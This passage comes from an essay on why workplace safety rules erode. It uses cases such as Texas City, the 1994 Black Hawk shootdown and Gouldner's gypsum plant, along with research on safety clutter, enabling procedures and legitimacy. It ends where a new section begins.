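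Inside this space people constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these small changes to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers also keep pushing for lower costs, and workers keep looking for ways to save effort. These pressures drive the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the limit of safety. A safety campaign can counter them, but in Rasmussen's view only for as long as the company keeps it up.

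Workers can easily tell when they are tired, and managers can tell when they are losing money, but both find it much harder to tell how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen argues that modern safety systems make this worse because they protect against the same danger in several ways. When someone drops one precaution, the others still work, so that person sees no effect.

Suppose a dangerous fault appears on one shift in 100, and two men check for it independently, each missing one fault in 100. A fault gets past both of them once in a million shifts. If the first man stops checking, the rate rises to one in 10,000, and he could easily work a whole career without finding out. If the second man also stops, perhaps because he relies on the first, the rate becomes one in 100. The first man's shortcut is now a hundred times more dangerous, though he has not changed how he works. The three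 men charged over one lamp at Cortonwood may be an example of this.

Rasmussen's main example is the Zeebrugge disaster, in which a ferry capsized outside a Belgian port. Different people had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to keep down costs in their own part of the business, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that if the company had prevented the act that triggered the accident, another act would very likely have triggered one later. He is also sceptical about simply adding a bigger safety margin, because people adapt and use it up. He would prefer to make the boundary of safe operation visible to workers and let them practise dealing with it.

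This model is useful but hard to test, because Rasmussen gives no way to measure how far a company is from the safety boundary. If one company has an accident and another does not, we can always say that the second has yet to reach the boundary. The model also combines two explanations. Safe outcomes make the danger hard to see, but the pressure comes from the money and effort that people save, which is closer to the view that rules lapse because breaking them brings no penalty. If a rule took no effort to follow, people might keep following it after any number of safe outcomes.

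### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Separate groups can also depart from a plan without realising that others still rely on it. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire*. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook concluded that the people involved had behaved much as anyone would expect.

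The written orders required fighters to search the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. Inside the zone, the helicopters also kept using the radio frequency and electronic identification code meant for flights outside it. On the day of the accident, the helicopters had entered about an hour before the F-15s, whose pilots had heard repeatedly that there would be no friendly helicopters there.

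An early entry did no harm unless the fighters mistook the helicopters for the enemy, and after many uneventful trips the helicopter crews had little reason to worry about the order in which aircraft entered. They did have some warning, because fighters kept locking their radar onto them. In October 1993, six months before the accident, helicopter pilots complained about this and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but nothing changed until after the shootdown.

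Unlike Snook, Leveson and colleagues think the problem lay with commanders who allowed these practices but failed to coordinate them with the fighter pilots' orders. One commander testified that he had heard the choice of radio frequency described as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. On this reading, "drift" is slightly misleading, since somebody in authority had approved important parts of the new practice. Drift also does not fully explain why the lead F-15 pilot fired without making a second pass to confirm what he had seen, or without giving the officer responsible for approving an attack time to intervene. Snook himself suggests that the rare chance of combat in peacetime played a part, which would explain the pilot's haste better than a long run of safe outcomes does.

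### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 provides a better test, because a computer had recorded how operators carried out earlier startups of the unit involved. To start it up, they had to pump liquid into a 170-foot tower, heat it and send the products to storage. The written procedure told them to fill the tower until the level gauge read 50%, or about six and a half feet. The gauge covered only a short range near the bottom, so once the liquid rose above about nine feet, the operators had no ready way to tell how much was in the tower.

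That day liquid flowed into the tower for three hours while none flowed out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the faulty gauge showed about eight feet and falling. The liquid overflowed through the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in or near trailers and injured 180 people.

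The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) covers all 19 start-ups of the unit from April 2000 through the fatal one. In 15, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. In 14, the pressure went past the alarm point. Only one start-up stayed within both limits, so 17 of the 18 before the fatal one exceeded at least one limit without a disaster. BP did not treat any of those 18 as abnormal or investigate them, although in two the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened.

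The level in the tower tended to swing during a start-up, and a low level could damage the furnace. The operators told investigators that they often filled the tower above the gauge's range to control these swings. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for slightly more than five. The Board concluded that the operators knew the risks of a low level but not those of a high one.

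This fits the idea that people learn from outcomes. Too little liquid could cause visible damage and delay the start-up, while too much had never caused a disaster that the operators knew of, so they learned to overfill the tower even though that was more dangerous. This habit also made the main high-level alarm useless as a warning. It sounded throughout the fatal start-up, but the operators expected it to because they meant to fill the tower past that point.

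The accident also fits Rasmussen's argument about hidden layers. Operators had overfilled the unit during many earlier start-ups without disaster, but this time several other protections failed at once. A second high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control system showed the flow into and out of the unit on different screens. The night shift left only a vague note about what it had done, and the operator at the controls had worked 29 days in a row.

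BP and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board disagreed about how much this habit explained. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) stresses that workers skipped steps in the procedure and used "local practices" to control the pressure. The Board, which interviewed 370 witnesses, put more weight on the conditions that made such practices normal. Managers had let the procedure go out of date while certifying every year that it was current. The procedure did not explain how to handle the swings in level, and operators could mark any step "not applicable". So the case also supports the view that people stop following rules because the rules are poor.

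The totals for the 19 start-ups do not show that operators departed from the procedure more often over time. Overfilling may already have been normal in 2000. The Board also found that experienced operators passed on what they had learned from earlier start-ups. A new operator could therefore have learned to overfill the tower from a colleague before he had seen for himself that it turned out safely. Such newcomers may never have taken the written limit seriously.

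### The problem of hindsight

People chose to study all these cases because they ended in disaster. Investigators who look for departures from procedure after an accident will almost certainly find some, because departures are also common when nothing goes wrong, as the hard-hat cameras at the petrochemical company showed. Rasmussen accepts this point, saying that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so it will be easy to find somebody who broke one. One official familiar with the Black Hawk inquiries said that they had identified more than 130 mistakes, and with that many, at least some were likely to look like drift. Vaughan also concedes that the damaged seals and loose foam looked like clear danger signals only in retrospect.

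The critics are right that departures from procedure are poor predictors of accidents. Anyone who had forecast an explosion at Texas City each time the operators broke a limit would have been wrong 17 times before the explosion happened. But the explanation that safe outcomes teach people to disregard the rule depends on most departures being harmless. If overfilling the tower had usually caused a fire, the operators would have stopped doing it. The explanation is therefore consistent with the same departures occurring in places where nothing fails.

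That reply makes the theory hard to refute, because it then fits both the accidents and the safe operations. It is more useful to ask whether people could have recognised the danger beforehand. At Texas City they could have, because the computer records were available to managers before the explosion, though engineers and supervisors said they did not know about the departures. Someone who read those records in 2004 could have seen that operators regularly filled the tower to a point where they could not tell how full it was. He could not have known that it would overflow a year later, but he would have had good reason to intervene whether or not it did. Most of the departures that the hard-hat cameras recorded, such as doing steps in a different order, would probably not give a similar reason to intervene.

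The Black Hawk pilots' complaint about the fighters' radar was also a warning made before the accident. The hindsight objection is stronger in the Challenger case, because NASA's engineers repeatedly examined the damaged seals in formal reviews and judged in good faith that the seals were safe enough to fly. A critic who says the engineers should have known better has to explain what they should have concluded from the data they had at the time, when an undamaged seal often followed a damaged one.

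The evidence that people keep breaking a rule after safe outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence that the safe outcomes cause them to. To show the cause, researchers would have to follow crews for several years, including crews at plants that never have a serious accident, and check whether they break a rule more often the longer nothing goes wrong. These inquiries could not do that because they started from an accident and worked backwards.

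## The view that many rules deserve to lose force

People who break a rule for years without harm may come to think it is unnecessary, and they are right if it never protected anyone. HSE's doubts about anti-vibration gloves suggest that a rule can fail to protect people. Some safety researchers think this happens often, and that when experienced operators drop a rule, managers should start by examining the rule.

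### Two pictures of a rule

*Working to rule, or working safely?*, a 2013 review by the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys, covers the literature on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and contrasts two views of them. In the first, rules are fixed limits that managers impose on fallible workers, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules are local working patterns that experts build from experience, and much of an operator's skill lies in adapting them to conditions that no rule writer could fully foresee.

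The first picture suits some rules. Hale, Borys and Adams point out in *Safety regulation* that everybody has to follow the same rule about which side of the road to drive on, and that people in an emergency may have no time to work out a rule for themselves. There is also evidence that deliberate rule-breaking is dangerous. In a survey of 1,656 drivers described in *Bending the rules*, those who reported more violations also had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and how much people drove. Reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents.

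There is also evidence for this view. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, James Reason writes that nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to bad procedures. He includes procedures that people could not find or did not know about, so this does not mean that 70% of the rules were wrong. He also cites a survey of a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56% of operators used "black books", their own informal accounts of how to do each job. So did 51% of managers, which counts against the view that managers write sound rules and workers fail to follow them.

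In the worst case, obeying a rule gets people killed. When fire broke out on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure told everyone to gather in the accommodation area. That area was directly in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to the bottom of the platform.

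Another North Sea study suggests that both pictures are partly right. *Bending the rules* reports that the answers of 182 offshore operators and supervisors on four topics accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. Two topics were about the work (whether people expected to have to bend the rules to get the job done, and whether planning was poor), and two were about the person (confidence in one's own skill, and readiness to see opportunities for shortcuts).

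### Railway shunters and unworkable rules

This argument often starts from Rebecca Lawton's 1998 study of 36 British railway shunters. She identified a series of violations, such as a shunter staying between two vehicles while he asked the driver to move them, and grouped them by possible reasons, including time pressure and a high workload. She concluded that the violations came from the organisation and the situation as well as from group norms and differences between individuals. British Rail was already concerned about such violations, and Free (1994) had studied shunters on its behalf in *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*.

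Lawton's study does not show that the shunters' rules were useless, because time pressure and workload can make people break good rules as well as bad ones. The rule against standing between moving wagons was unworkable where the couplings were too short, but it was still needed, and scrapping it would not have reduced the danger. Couplings that shunters could fasten after the wagons had stopped would have removed the reason for breaking it.

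Reason explains how rules become unworkable. After an accident, somebody usually amends the procedures to forbid an action that contributed to it. Over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the actions the job requires may stay the same. Eventually people cannot do some tasks without breaking the rules.

Investigators can describe the same accident using either picture. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Rail Accident Report* (2007) on an accident involving Basford Hall Yard gives the underlying cause as shunting staff not always following the rules. But it also lists several contributory factors that had little to do with their attitude. The working method for one siding had too few controls to stop people taking vehicles from it by mistake, and the process for issuing and explaining local instructions was inadequate. The shunter may also have been short of time.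 A manager who read only the underlying cause might order more discipline instead of rewriting the method to address the contributory factors.

### How needless rules pile up

Some rules are workable but pointless. Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three mechanisms that Rae's group identified:

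- Duplication means doing several similar things that serve the same purpose. One supervisor told Raheemy's team that a crew had heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings on one day, for one task.
- Generalization means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense, for instance by making office staff follow the same precautions as people who do high-risk work in the field.
- Over-specification means adding so much detail that a simple precaution becomes a bureaucratic chore.

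These mechanisms would matter less if companies removed rules as readily as they added them. Rae's group argued that safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and that accidents and outside pressure often give companies a reason to add them, while reasons to remove them seldom arise. Hale and colleagues describe a similar problem among government regulators, who are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for regulating an old one too heavily. A company manager presumably faces the same incentive, since he will be held responsible if he drops a check and somebody gets hurt, but will get little credit for the hours saved if nothing happens.

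Mascini (2005) observes in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* that governments and companies usually tighten the rules after a man-made disaster because they see rule-breaking as a major cause. He notes that this response assumes that the rules are good and the people who broke them are wrong, assumptions he examines at a coke factory.

Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from Australian construction firms, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. Their examples show how one layer of paperwork leads to the next. A union representative complained of 32-page safe work method statements, which set out how to do a risky job. An employers' representative said that some reached 60 to 90 pages and that everybody knew nobody read them. So companies introduced a short risk-assessment card that workers filled in on the spot.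 It covered much the same hazards, but the long document stayed in use. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors a year, who disagreed about what his safety system should contain, so he kept rewriting it.

### Clutter on American building sites

Raheemy and colleagues published their own study of clutter in June 2026. They held three sessions of about seven hours each with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 active building and utility sites, where he followed crews through whole shifts and talked to 26 people. In a pilot, workers had found it hard to talk about clutter in the abstract, so he asked about the safety tasks they were doing at the time.

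The team concluded that "clutter" should describe a wasteful feature of a safety activity rather than the whole activity. A briefing before a job may be useful even if its third repetition is not. They sorted these features into 11 types in four families. They call the first three families "conditional" clutter, because better design could make the activity useful. They call the fourth "pure" clutter and think companies should remove it.

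| Family | Types | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A work permit needs four signatures, though only one of the departments has relevant oversight |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A crew holds its pre-job meeting in a trailer, long before the work and away from it |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | The company stores lessons from past incidents in files that people give up searching |
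| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New workers receive training on tasks that the job no longer involves |

Some of this clutter took a lot of time. One participant spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four overlapping forms. Another described a crew that had three meetings, the first at 6:25, before starting work at 9:25.

The obsolete practices had usually made sense once. One participant said the old induction training stayed "because it has always been there", and another described a general safety policy that no longer matched the work. A contractor told Lim and colleagues about a firm that had begun tracking its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in a journey management form. The contractor said nobody had asked whether the form added anything. It may have added very little, though a form can make drivers plan their rest stops before they leave, which a tracking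 device cannot do.

Nearly all the roles that Raheemy's team lists among its 26 site participants involved supervising other people or working in safety, so the study is mostly about people who enforce safety rules every day. One of them, a foreman, described many of these activities as a "check in the box process". Enforcers who think a safety check is empty are unlikely to insist that anybody else does it properly.

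But the study recorded which activities practitioners considered wasteful, not whether those activities prevented injuries. The researchers say that other people might see the same activity as protective. They chose sites for variety, so they cannot say how common each type is. The expert panel also came from members of the research alliance that funded the work, who may have been more interested in the subject than most of the industry.

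AIHS, an Australian professional body for health and safety, was less careful in its news summary, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*. The summary presents the growth of unproductive safety work as a significant reason why serious injuries in North American construction have stopped falling. The paper says that a direct causal link needs more evidence, which the summary acknowledges only at the end.

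### The effect of empty rules on good ones

The more serious objection to clutter is that it weakens the rules that do protect people. Nobody has time to follow every rule, and working out which ones matter also takes time. So a worker may stop trying to tell them apart and treat each new rule like the rest.

Suppose a form has 40 items, two of which guard against fatal accidents, and a foreman has time to think properly about ten. If he picks ten at random, the chance that he considers both vital items is 10/40 × 9/39, or about 6%. If somebody cuts the form to ten items and keeps those two, he can consider both every time. An experienced foreman would not pick at random, because he would know which items had mattered before. A newcomer's choices would be closer to random, and so would those of anyone facing a danger that had not yet hurt somebody he knew.

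Clutter can also teach people to comply only on the surface. A foreman who signs four forms every morning without reading them is likely to treat a fifth the same way, even if it concerns a lethal hazard. Hale and colleagues add that when a rule seems impracticable, operators and their immediate supervisors often work together to get round it, and a culture of non-compliance develops. Supervisors then find it harder to enforce good rules, because their crews have seen them help to break impracticable ones.

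This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly what people say about their own work. Some evidence even suggests that workers still distinguish between jobs where written procedures matter and jobs where they think they do not. In the petrochemical survey that Reason cites, people reported about 80% use of procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 10% for maintenance. Their judgment was not always reassuring, however, since only 30% said they used procedures when solving problems, including safety-critical ones.

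### The limits of an operator's judgement

An operator's complaint about a rule he deals with every day is good evidence that the rule is a nuisance, but much weaker evidence that it is useless, because the accident the rule guards against may never happen in his career.

*Bending the rules* gives two further reasons for doubt. First, people who have broken a rule for long enough may no longer notice that they are breaking it, so the violation does not affect their opinion of the procedures. When they do criticise a procedure, they may mainly be remembering the last time they had to break it. Second, a violation often becomes deadly only when it coincides with somebody else's error. A maintenance worker who skips a full electrical isolation may be safe until a colleague switches on the wrong machine. The worker assumes that everyone else will do the right thing, which his own skill cannot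 ensure.

The North Sea results also make it harder to rely on expertise alone. Confidence in one's own ability was one of four predictors of rule-breaking, so the people most willing to exempt themselves may simply be the most confident. In a related offshore study, the researchers classed 63% of respondents as "wolves", who had no great problem with bending rules whether or not they had recently done so. Some of them surely had good reasons, but a person's view that a particular rule is pointless is weaker evidence if he is relaxed about breaking rules in general.

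The Piper Alpha case does not resolve this objection. The divers who left could see that the platform was on fire, so they had immediate evidence that the instruction might be wrong. The electrician whose partner is sitting in the van has no such evidence about the rule on working in pairs.

Defenders of the operators can accept all this and still object to leaving the rule alone. They argue that operators should help to review rules, which is different from each operator privately deciding which rules apply to him. The second part of *Working to rule, or working safely?* proposes regular, explicit discussion between operators and first-line supervisors, who then bring in technical, safety and legal experts. Hale and colleagues set out the full cycle in nine steps:

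1. Monitor how individuals and groups use the existing rules, and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate whether each rule works, looking at errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Carry out the rules and deal with exceptions.
5. Redesign or scrap bad and superfluous rules.
6. Analyse how the work is really done and what could go wrong, and decide which precautions need a rule at all.
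7. Write the rules.
8. Test and approve them, and keep a record.
9. Explain them and train people to use and adapt them.

The cycle for an existing rule starts with monitoring, so a violation is a reason to check whether the rule or the person is at fault. Hale and colleagues want operators to take part above all in evaluating rules and in steps 5 to 8. They warn that the cycle can break down when a distant regulator imposes detailed rules. A company cannot change or scrap such a rule even when it sees that the rule does not fit its work, so managers have less reason to evaluate the rule and may settle for token compliance.

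*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch air force squadron whose members improved how they worked without a review. The researchers interviewed 12 of the unit's 55 members and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety and productivity conflicted. Some of the squadron's solutions were sensible and legal. Requesting land for training took at least two weeks of paperwork, so the squadron put all the necessary information on a single page. But members passed their routines on informally, and the researchers found no evidence that anybody had tested them for new risks or shared them as good practice elsewhere. The researchers had chosen this squadron because it seemed good at such solutions, so other units may have fewer worth sharing.

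When operators privately exempt themselves from a rule, other units don't learn about a good shortcut, and nobody with wider knowledge gets a chance to notice a dangerous one. The Black Hawk crews over northern Iraq had routines that worked well enough for them, but the fighter pilots did not know about those routines. Operators do have a reason to keep quiet. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues expect that managers who believe in full compliance will try to stop an unofficial routine, so a crew that reports its shortcut may lose it.

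Review also has to draw on more than the operators' experience. Twenty workers who have each broken a rule for a year have together worked only as many shifts as one of them will in twenty years, so they may well have no accident to report. If they met to discuss the rule, they would probably agree that it was unnecessary. They need somebody at the meeting who can explain how the accident would happen and who knows the records of other plants. Even that may not be enough. NASA's engineers had formal reviews and good records and still approved the damaged seals. Hale and Borys themselves offered their framework for others to test in the field.

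Still, a review could have improved the rule that made electricians work in pairs. The electricians knew which jobs left the second man with nothing to do, and the company presumably knew things about falls and passing traffic that a single crew did not. Together they might have limited the rule to certain sites, given the second man useful work at the foot of the lift, or kept the rule and explained it better. If the safety adviser's suspicion was right, the crews quietly made their own arrangement instead.

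## The view that rules hold only when those who apply them accept them

If the electricians did quietly get round the rule on working in pairs, they may never have accepted it. The company had decided on it, and the men at the lift had to work under it. Some sociologists and psychologists think acceptance matters more than how well a rule is written. In their view, people reliably follow a rule only if they think it legitimate, meaning that its author was entitled to make it and that it serves a purpose they share. Otherwise they follow it only while somebody is watching.

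### Three kinds of rule at a gypsum plant

Much of this thinking goes back to the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who wrote about "mock rules". In the late 1940s he led a team studying an American company that mined gypsum and made it into wallboard. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, Gouldner (1954) distinguished three patterns according to who supported a rule. In *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, Burawoy (1982) shows how each pattern grew out of particular rules at the plant.

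The plant had a no-smoking rule, but people followed it only when the safety inspector visited. The pressure for it came from outside, and neither managers nor workers took it seriously. Gouldner called this mock bureaucracy. According to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast episode on Gouldner's book, such rules usually come from higher up and mean nothing to the people on the site.

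By contrast, managers and workers had agreed on the plant's other safety rules, and managers relied on teaching more than on punishment. Workers also defended some rules that restricted their supervisors, such as those on safety conditions. Gouldner called this pattern representative bureaucracy.

Gouldner's example of punishment-centred bureaucracy was a rule against absence, which managers imposed and backed with discipline. He put rules that workers force on reluctant managers in the same category.

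A factory usually bans smoking to prevent fires, so the mock rule was arguably a safety rule too. These categories depend on who supports a rule, but a rule that nobody supports may still protect people.

### The end of the leniency

Until 1948 managers at the plant enforced few rules and forgave a good deal, and in return the men were cooperative and loyal. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern. Then the plant manager, Old Doug, died, and senior management replaced him with Vincent Peele to increase production. (All names in the study are fictitious.) Peele brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. He made it harder for men to change jobs and stopped letting injured workers recuperate in the sample room.

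The workers lost much of their willingness to obey. Two years after the researchers arrived, when another manager had replaced Peele, the men walked out in a wildcat strike, which their union had not authorised. Gouldner thought managers had broken an unwritten understanding by replacing trust with rules and punishment. He also argued that such rules may limit the effects of a conflict without removing its cause.

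Burawoy doubts that the new manager alone explains what happened. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the old leniency. The company had begun installing new machinery worth $1.5 million shortly before Old Doug died. It also faced more competition after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Old Doug might have had to tighten discipline too if he had lived. The men's grievances before the strike included broken promises, an aggressive company engineer, anxiety about the new machines, and foremen who did production work themselves. None of these grievances concerned a safety rule, so the strike is better evidence about consent at work in general than about why people stop taking precautions.

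The miners' case tests more directly whether a rule can survive without acceptance. They successfully resisted the rule against absence, which Gouldner explained by their shared beliefs, their solidarity, and a feeling that dangerous work entitled them to resist. Burawoy replies that soldiers also do dangerous work, under close supervision and elaborate rules. South African mines relied on military discipline and brutal coercion, which was possible because black workers had few rights. So managers can make people follow rules they hate if those people have little power to refuse. But someone still has to keep watching them, and a company can't easily supervise every electrician that closely.

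### The foreman's bargain

The old leniency at the gypsum plant was a kind of trade, and foremen elsewhere make the same trade on a smaller scale. A foreman can order a man to be at his post, but not to care about a late job or mention that a machine sounds wrong. He needs the men to do these things willingly, and he often has little money or promotion to offer in return. But he can overlook a cigarette or a long lunch break, and the men know he could stop. Strict rules even help him, because overlooking something is a favour only if it is forbidden.

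*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes a similar arrangement in traditional car factories. Engineers used handbooks to work out the best method for each job and the time it should take. But they knew little about conditions on the line, and foremen under pressure to produce preferred to let the workers improvise. The official method disappeared, and managers kept the time standard to catch workers who were slacking.

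Peele's new rules threatened this kind of trade because they also gave him a way to check on subordinates he did not trust. A foreman whose boss holds him to the rule book has less to offer his men. Adler and Borys cite a study of police officers and support staff in which formalisation was only weakly related to emotional exhaustion, while how flexibly managers interpreted the procedures predicted it much better.

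The bargain can make work safer, since men are more likely to admit a near miss to a foreman who won't report them. It becomes dangerous when he wins their goodwill by letting them break a rule that protects them. Suppose, as before, that breaking a rule causes an accident once in 10,000 shifts, and that a foreman lets all ten of his men break it. They work 2,500 shifts a year between them, so he has a 78% chance of getting through the year without an accident. Over five years his chance falls to 29%, but he benefits from their goodwill every day, and by then he may be in charge of another crew.

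If a foreman ignored lateness, his own boss might notice the lost output within a week. Rules against rare accidents are among the easiest for him to relax in exchange for his men's cooperation, because an accident will probably not happen this year. He may relax them even if he thinks they have value, as long as he needs that cooperation today more than he fears an accident.

### Procedures that people can use

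Gouldner thought a rule would become punishment-centred if it covered a matter on which managers' and workers' interests conflicted. Adler and Borys reply that the cause often runs the other way, because a bad rule can create a conflict. They drew on the design of machines to explain why employees see some rules as good and others as bad.

In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people walked away from paper jams rather than try to clear them. Xerox redesigned the machines so that users could see how they worked and fix routine problems, rather than trying to build a copier that needed no intelligence from its user. Because users could now clear jams themselves, jams mattered less even if they happened just as often.

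Adler and Borys apply the same distinction to procedures. A coercive procedure is a means of forcing effort and compliance out of people whom managers don't trust. An enabling procedure helps people master their work, partly by passing on what others have learned. The two differ in four features:

| Feature | Coercive procedure | Enabling procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Managers treat every departure as suspect | Users can deal with problems themselves, and a breakdown is a reason to improve the procedure |
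| Internal transparency | Workers get a list of duties without reasons | Workers learn the reason for each step and can see how well they are doing |
| Global transparency | Workers know only about their own task | Workers know how their task fits into the whole |
| Flexibility | Only a superior can approve skipping a step | Users have guidance on when they can vary the steps |

The road workers who remembered the rules but had forgotten the reasons for them lacked internal transparency. The helicopter crews over northern Iraq lacked global transparency because they did not know what the fighter pilots had been told to expect.

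An enabling procedure can still be very strict. At the NUMMI car plant in Fremont, California, which used Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors together set out in great detail the best way to do each job. The workers timed themselves, and the company did without methods engineers. If a worker departed from the agreed method, either the worker needed more training or the method needed revising. One worker, who had worked for General Motors on the same site, said he followed the procedure "because it makes sense". Users of AI agents also wrote their own permission rules in a 2026 experiment.

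Adler and Borys contrast NUMMI with a company that was proud of its recent certification under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Its engineers wrote the procedures and made workers sign them like contracts. Managers said this would let them trace the cause of any quality problem, but workers thought their superiors were protecting themselves. One complained that discussion of the procedure went only one way, from the engineers to the workers. Secret and inefficient shortcuts were common.

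A procedure's design does not determine how managers will use it. Another company introduced a tracking system to make product changes easier to follow. Within months, managers under time pressure were using it to push their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager had to intervene and insist that people use procedures as "tools, not weapons".

This theory is useful, but it mainly explains attitudes. The earlier studies that Adler and Borys wanted to reconcile measured outcomes such as job satisfaction, stress and alienation, and found that formal rules sometimes improved them and sometimes made them worse. Workers are presumably more likely to follow a procedure they like, but we cannot infer from this how many accidents the procedure prevents.

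Clearing photocopier jams is also a misleading model for some safety rules, because someone who clears a jam badly finds out at once and can try again. An electrician who works without a partner gets no such feedback, so he has to rely on someone else's explanation of the rule.

Adler and Borys accept that the enabling approach is unavailable when workers' goals differ from the organisation's. Burawoy has a similar doubt about Gouldner's representative rules. He argues that workers and managers who agree about safety may still disagree about how to organise the work or what counts as a fair day's work.

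For many safety rules, though, these questions are hard to separate. The limit on vibrating tools, for instance, also limited how much work a crew could finish. People who agree that hands are worth protecting can still disagree about who should pay for the lost hours. Adler himself later argued in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* that employees typically experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at the same time.

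### Obligation and fear

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleague Steven Blader tried to measure how much acceptance matters by comparing two reasons for following rules at work. One is that people want rewards and fear penalties, which they call command and control. The other is that people feel they ought to follow the rules, which they call self-regulation. This feeling can come from believing that the organisation has a right to be obeyed or that its values match one's own.

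*Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) describes two studies, one of corporate bankers and the other of a large and varied sample of American employees. The researchers distinguished how often people followed the rules in general from whether they followed them when nobody would find out. In both samples, employees' sense of obligation influenced rule-following more than rewards and penalties did. Legitimacy and shared values each had a separate effect. Tyler finds it especially striking that these beliefs were linked to obedience when nobody was checking. Companies need this obedience from people who work unobserved, such as an electrician's partner on an empty road.

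Tyler argues that penalties achieve little. He cites an estimate from his earlier book with Blader that incentives explain around 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour, and a review of drug laws in which deterrence explained about 5% of the variation in drug use.

These effects are larger than they sound. If incentives explain 10% of the variation in behaviour, the correlation between the two is about 0.32. Assuming that the strength of workers' incentives and how well they follow the rules are both normally distributed, about 60% of workers in the top half for incentives would also be in the top half for rule-following, compared with 40% of the rest. A company would probably welcome that difference. The 10% figure also leaves out some of what penalties achieve. A penalty that all employees face equally can't explain why some obey more than others, even if they would all behave worse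 without it.

We should also be cautious about the effect of legitimacy. The researchers relied on employees' reports of their own conduct, and someone who respects his company may prefer to think of himself as obedient. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who already follow a rule come to believe it is right. Tyler's examples of rule-breaking include taking office supplies and claiming sick leave when healthy. Bankers' reasons for obeying such rules may not apply to miners who lost pay whenever they walked back to relight a lamp.

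Tyler thinks people accept rules mainly when they believe the organisation makes decisions fairly, though he notes that not every study has supported this. The unequal sentences the Whitehaven magistrates gave in 1883 show why miners might have doubted that decisions were fair. A miner could have believed in safety lamps and still had little respect for the people who enforced the lamp rules.

Features of the rule may also matter. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry, 2018) links obedience to whether a rule is written down and consistent. A foreman who trades away a rule one day and enforces it the next makes it less consistent, whatever his men think of its purpose.

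### When a crew agrees on the wrong thing

A crew can agree to drop a rule that protects it. The miners at the Yough slope in Pennsylvania stood by their fire boss even after his false safety report. They plainly regarded him as legitimate, but that would not have prevented an explosion. Everybody at the gypsum plant could agree to ignore the smoking ban and still be wrong about the risk of fire. If a company lets crews choose their own rules, they may eagerly follow rules that don't protect them.

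Those who stress acceptance can reply that acceptance explains what people will do and was never meant to test whether they are right. A sound rule that a crew rejects will protect them only while somebody is watching, so the company has to persuade the crew as well as get the rule right. Getting the rule right takes evidence, which the crew's agreement can't replace.

Adler and Borys describe a company that kept these two tasks apart. It had a complicated procedure for making minor changes to its products, and its engineers sometimes secretly skipped steps when they were short of time. A task force redesigning the procedure discovered this and analyzed the steps, rather than ordering the engineers to obey or simply giving in to them. It found that the steps were safe to skip in some cases. The new procedure offered four processes, with guidance on which to choose, so the engineers could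 take these shortcuts openly. The task force used the disobedience to identify which steps to examine, but based its decision on the analysis.

That was a fairly easy case, because once the procedure allowed safe shortcuts, the engineers had less reason to take others. It is harder to know what to do when the check shows that the rule is needed and people still don't follow it. More explanation may not help much, since the road workers exceeded the exposure limit even when they knew somebody with white finger.

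Acceptance is also not always enough. Pennsylvania's miners wanted safety laws, but many still would not fetch props when they weren't paid for the time. Explaining better why roofs fall would not have changed that. Somebody had to pay for the time or check that the prop was in place.

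## The view that rules lapse when breaking them costs nothing

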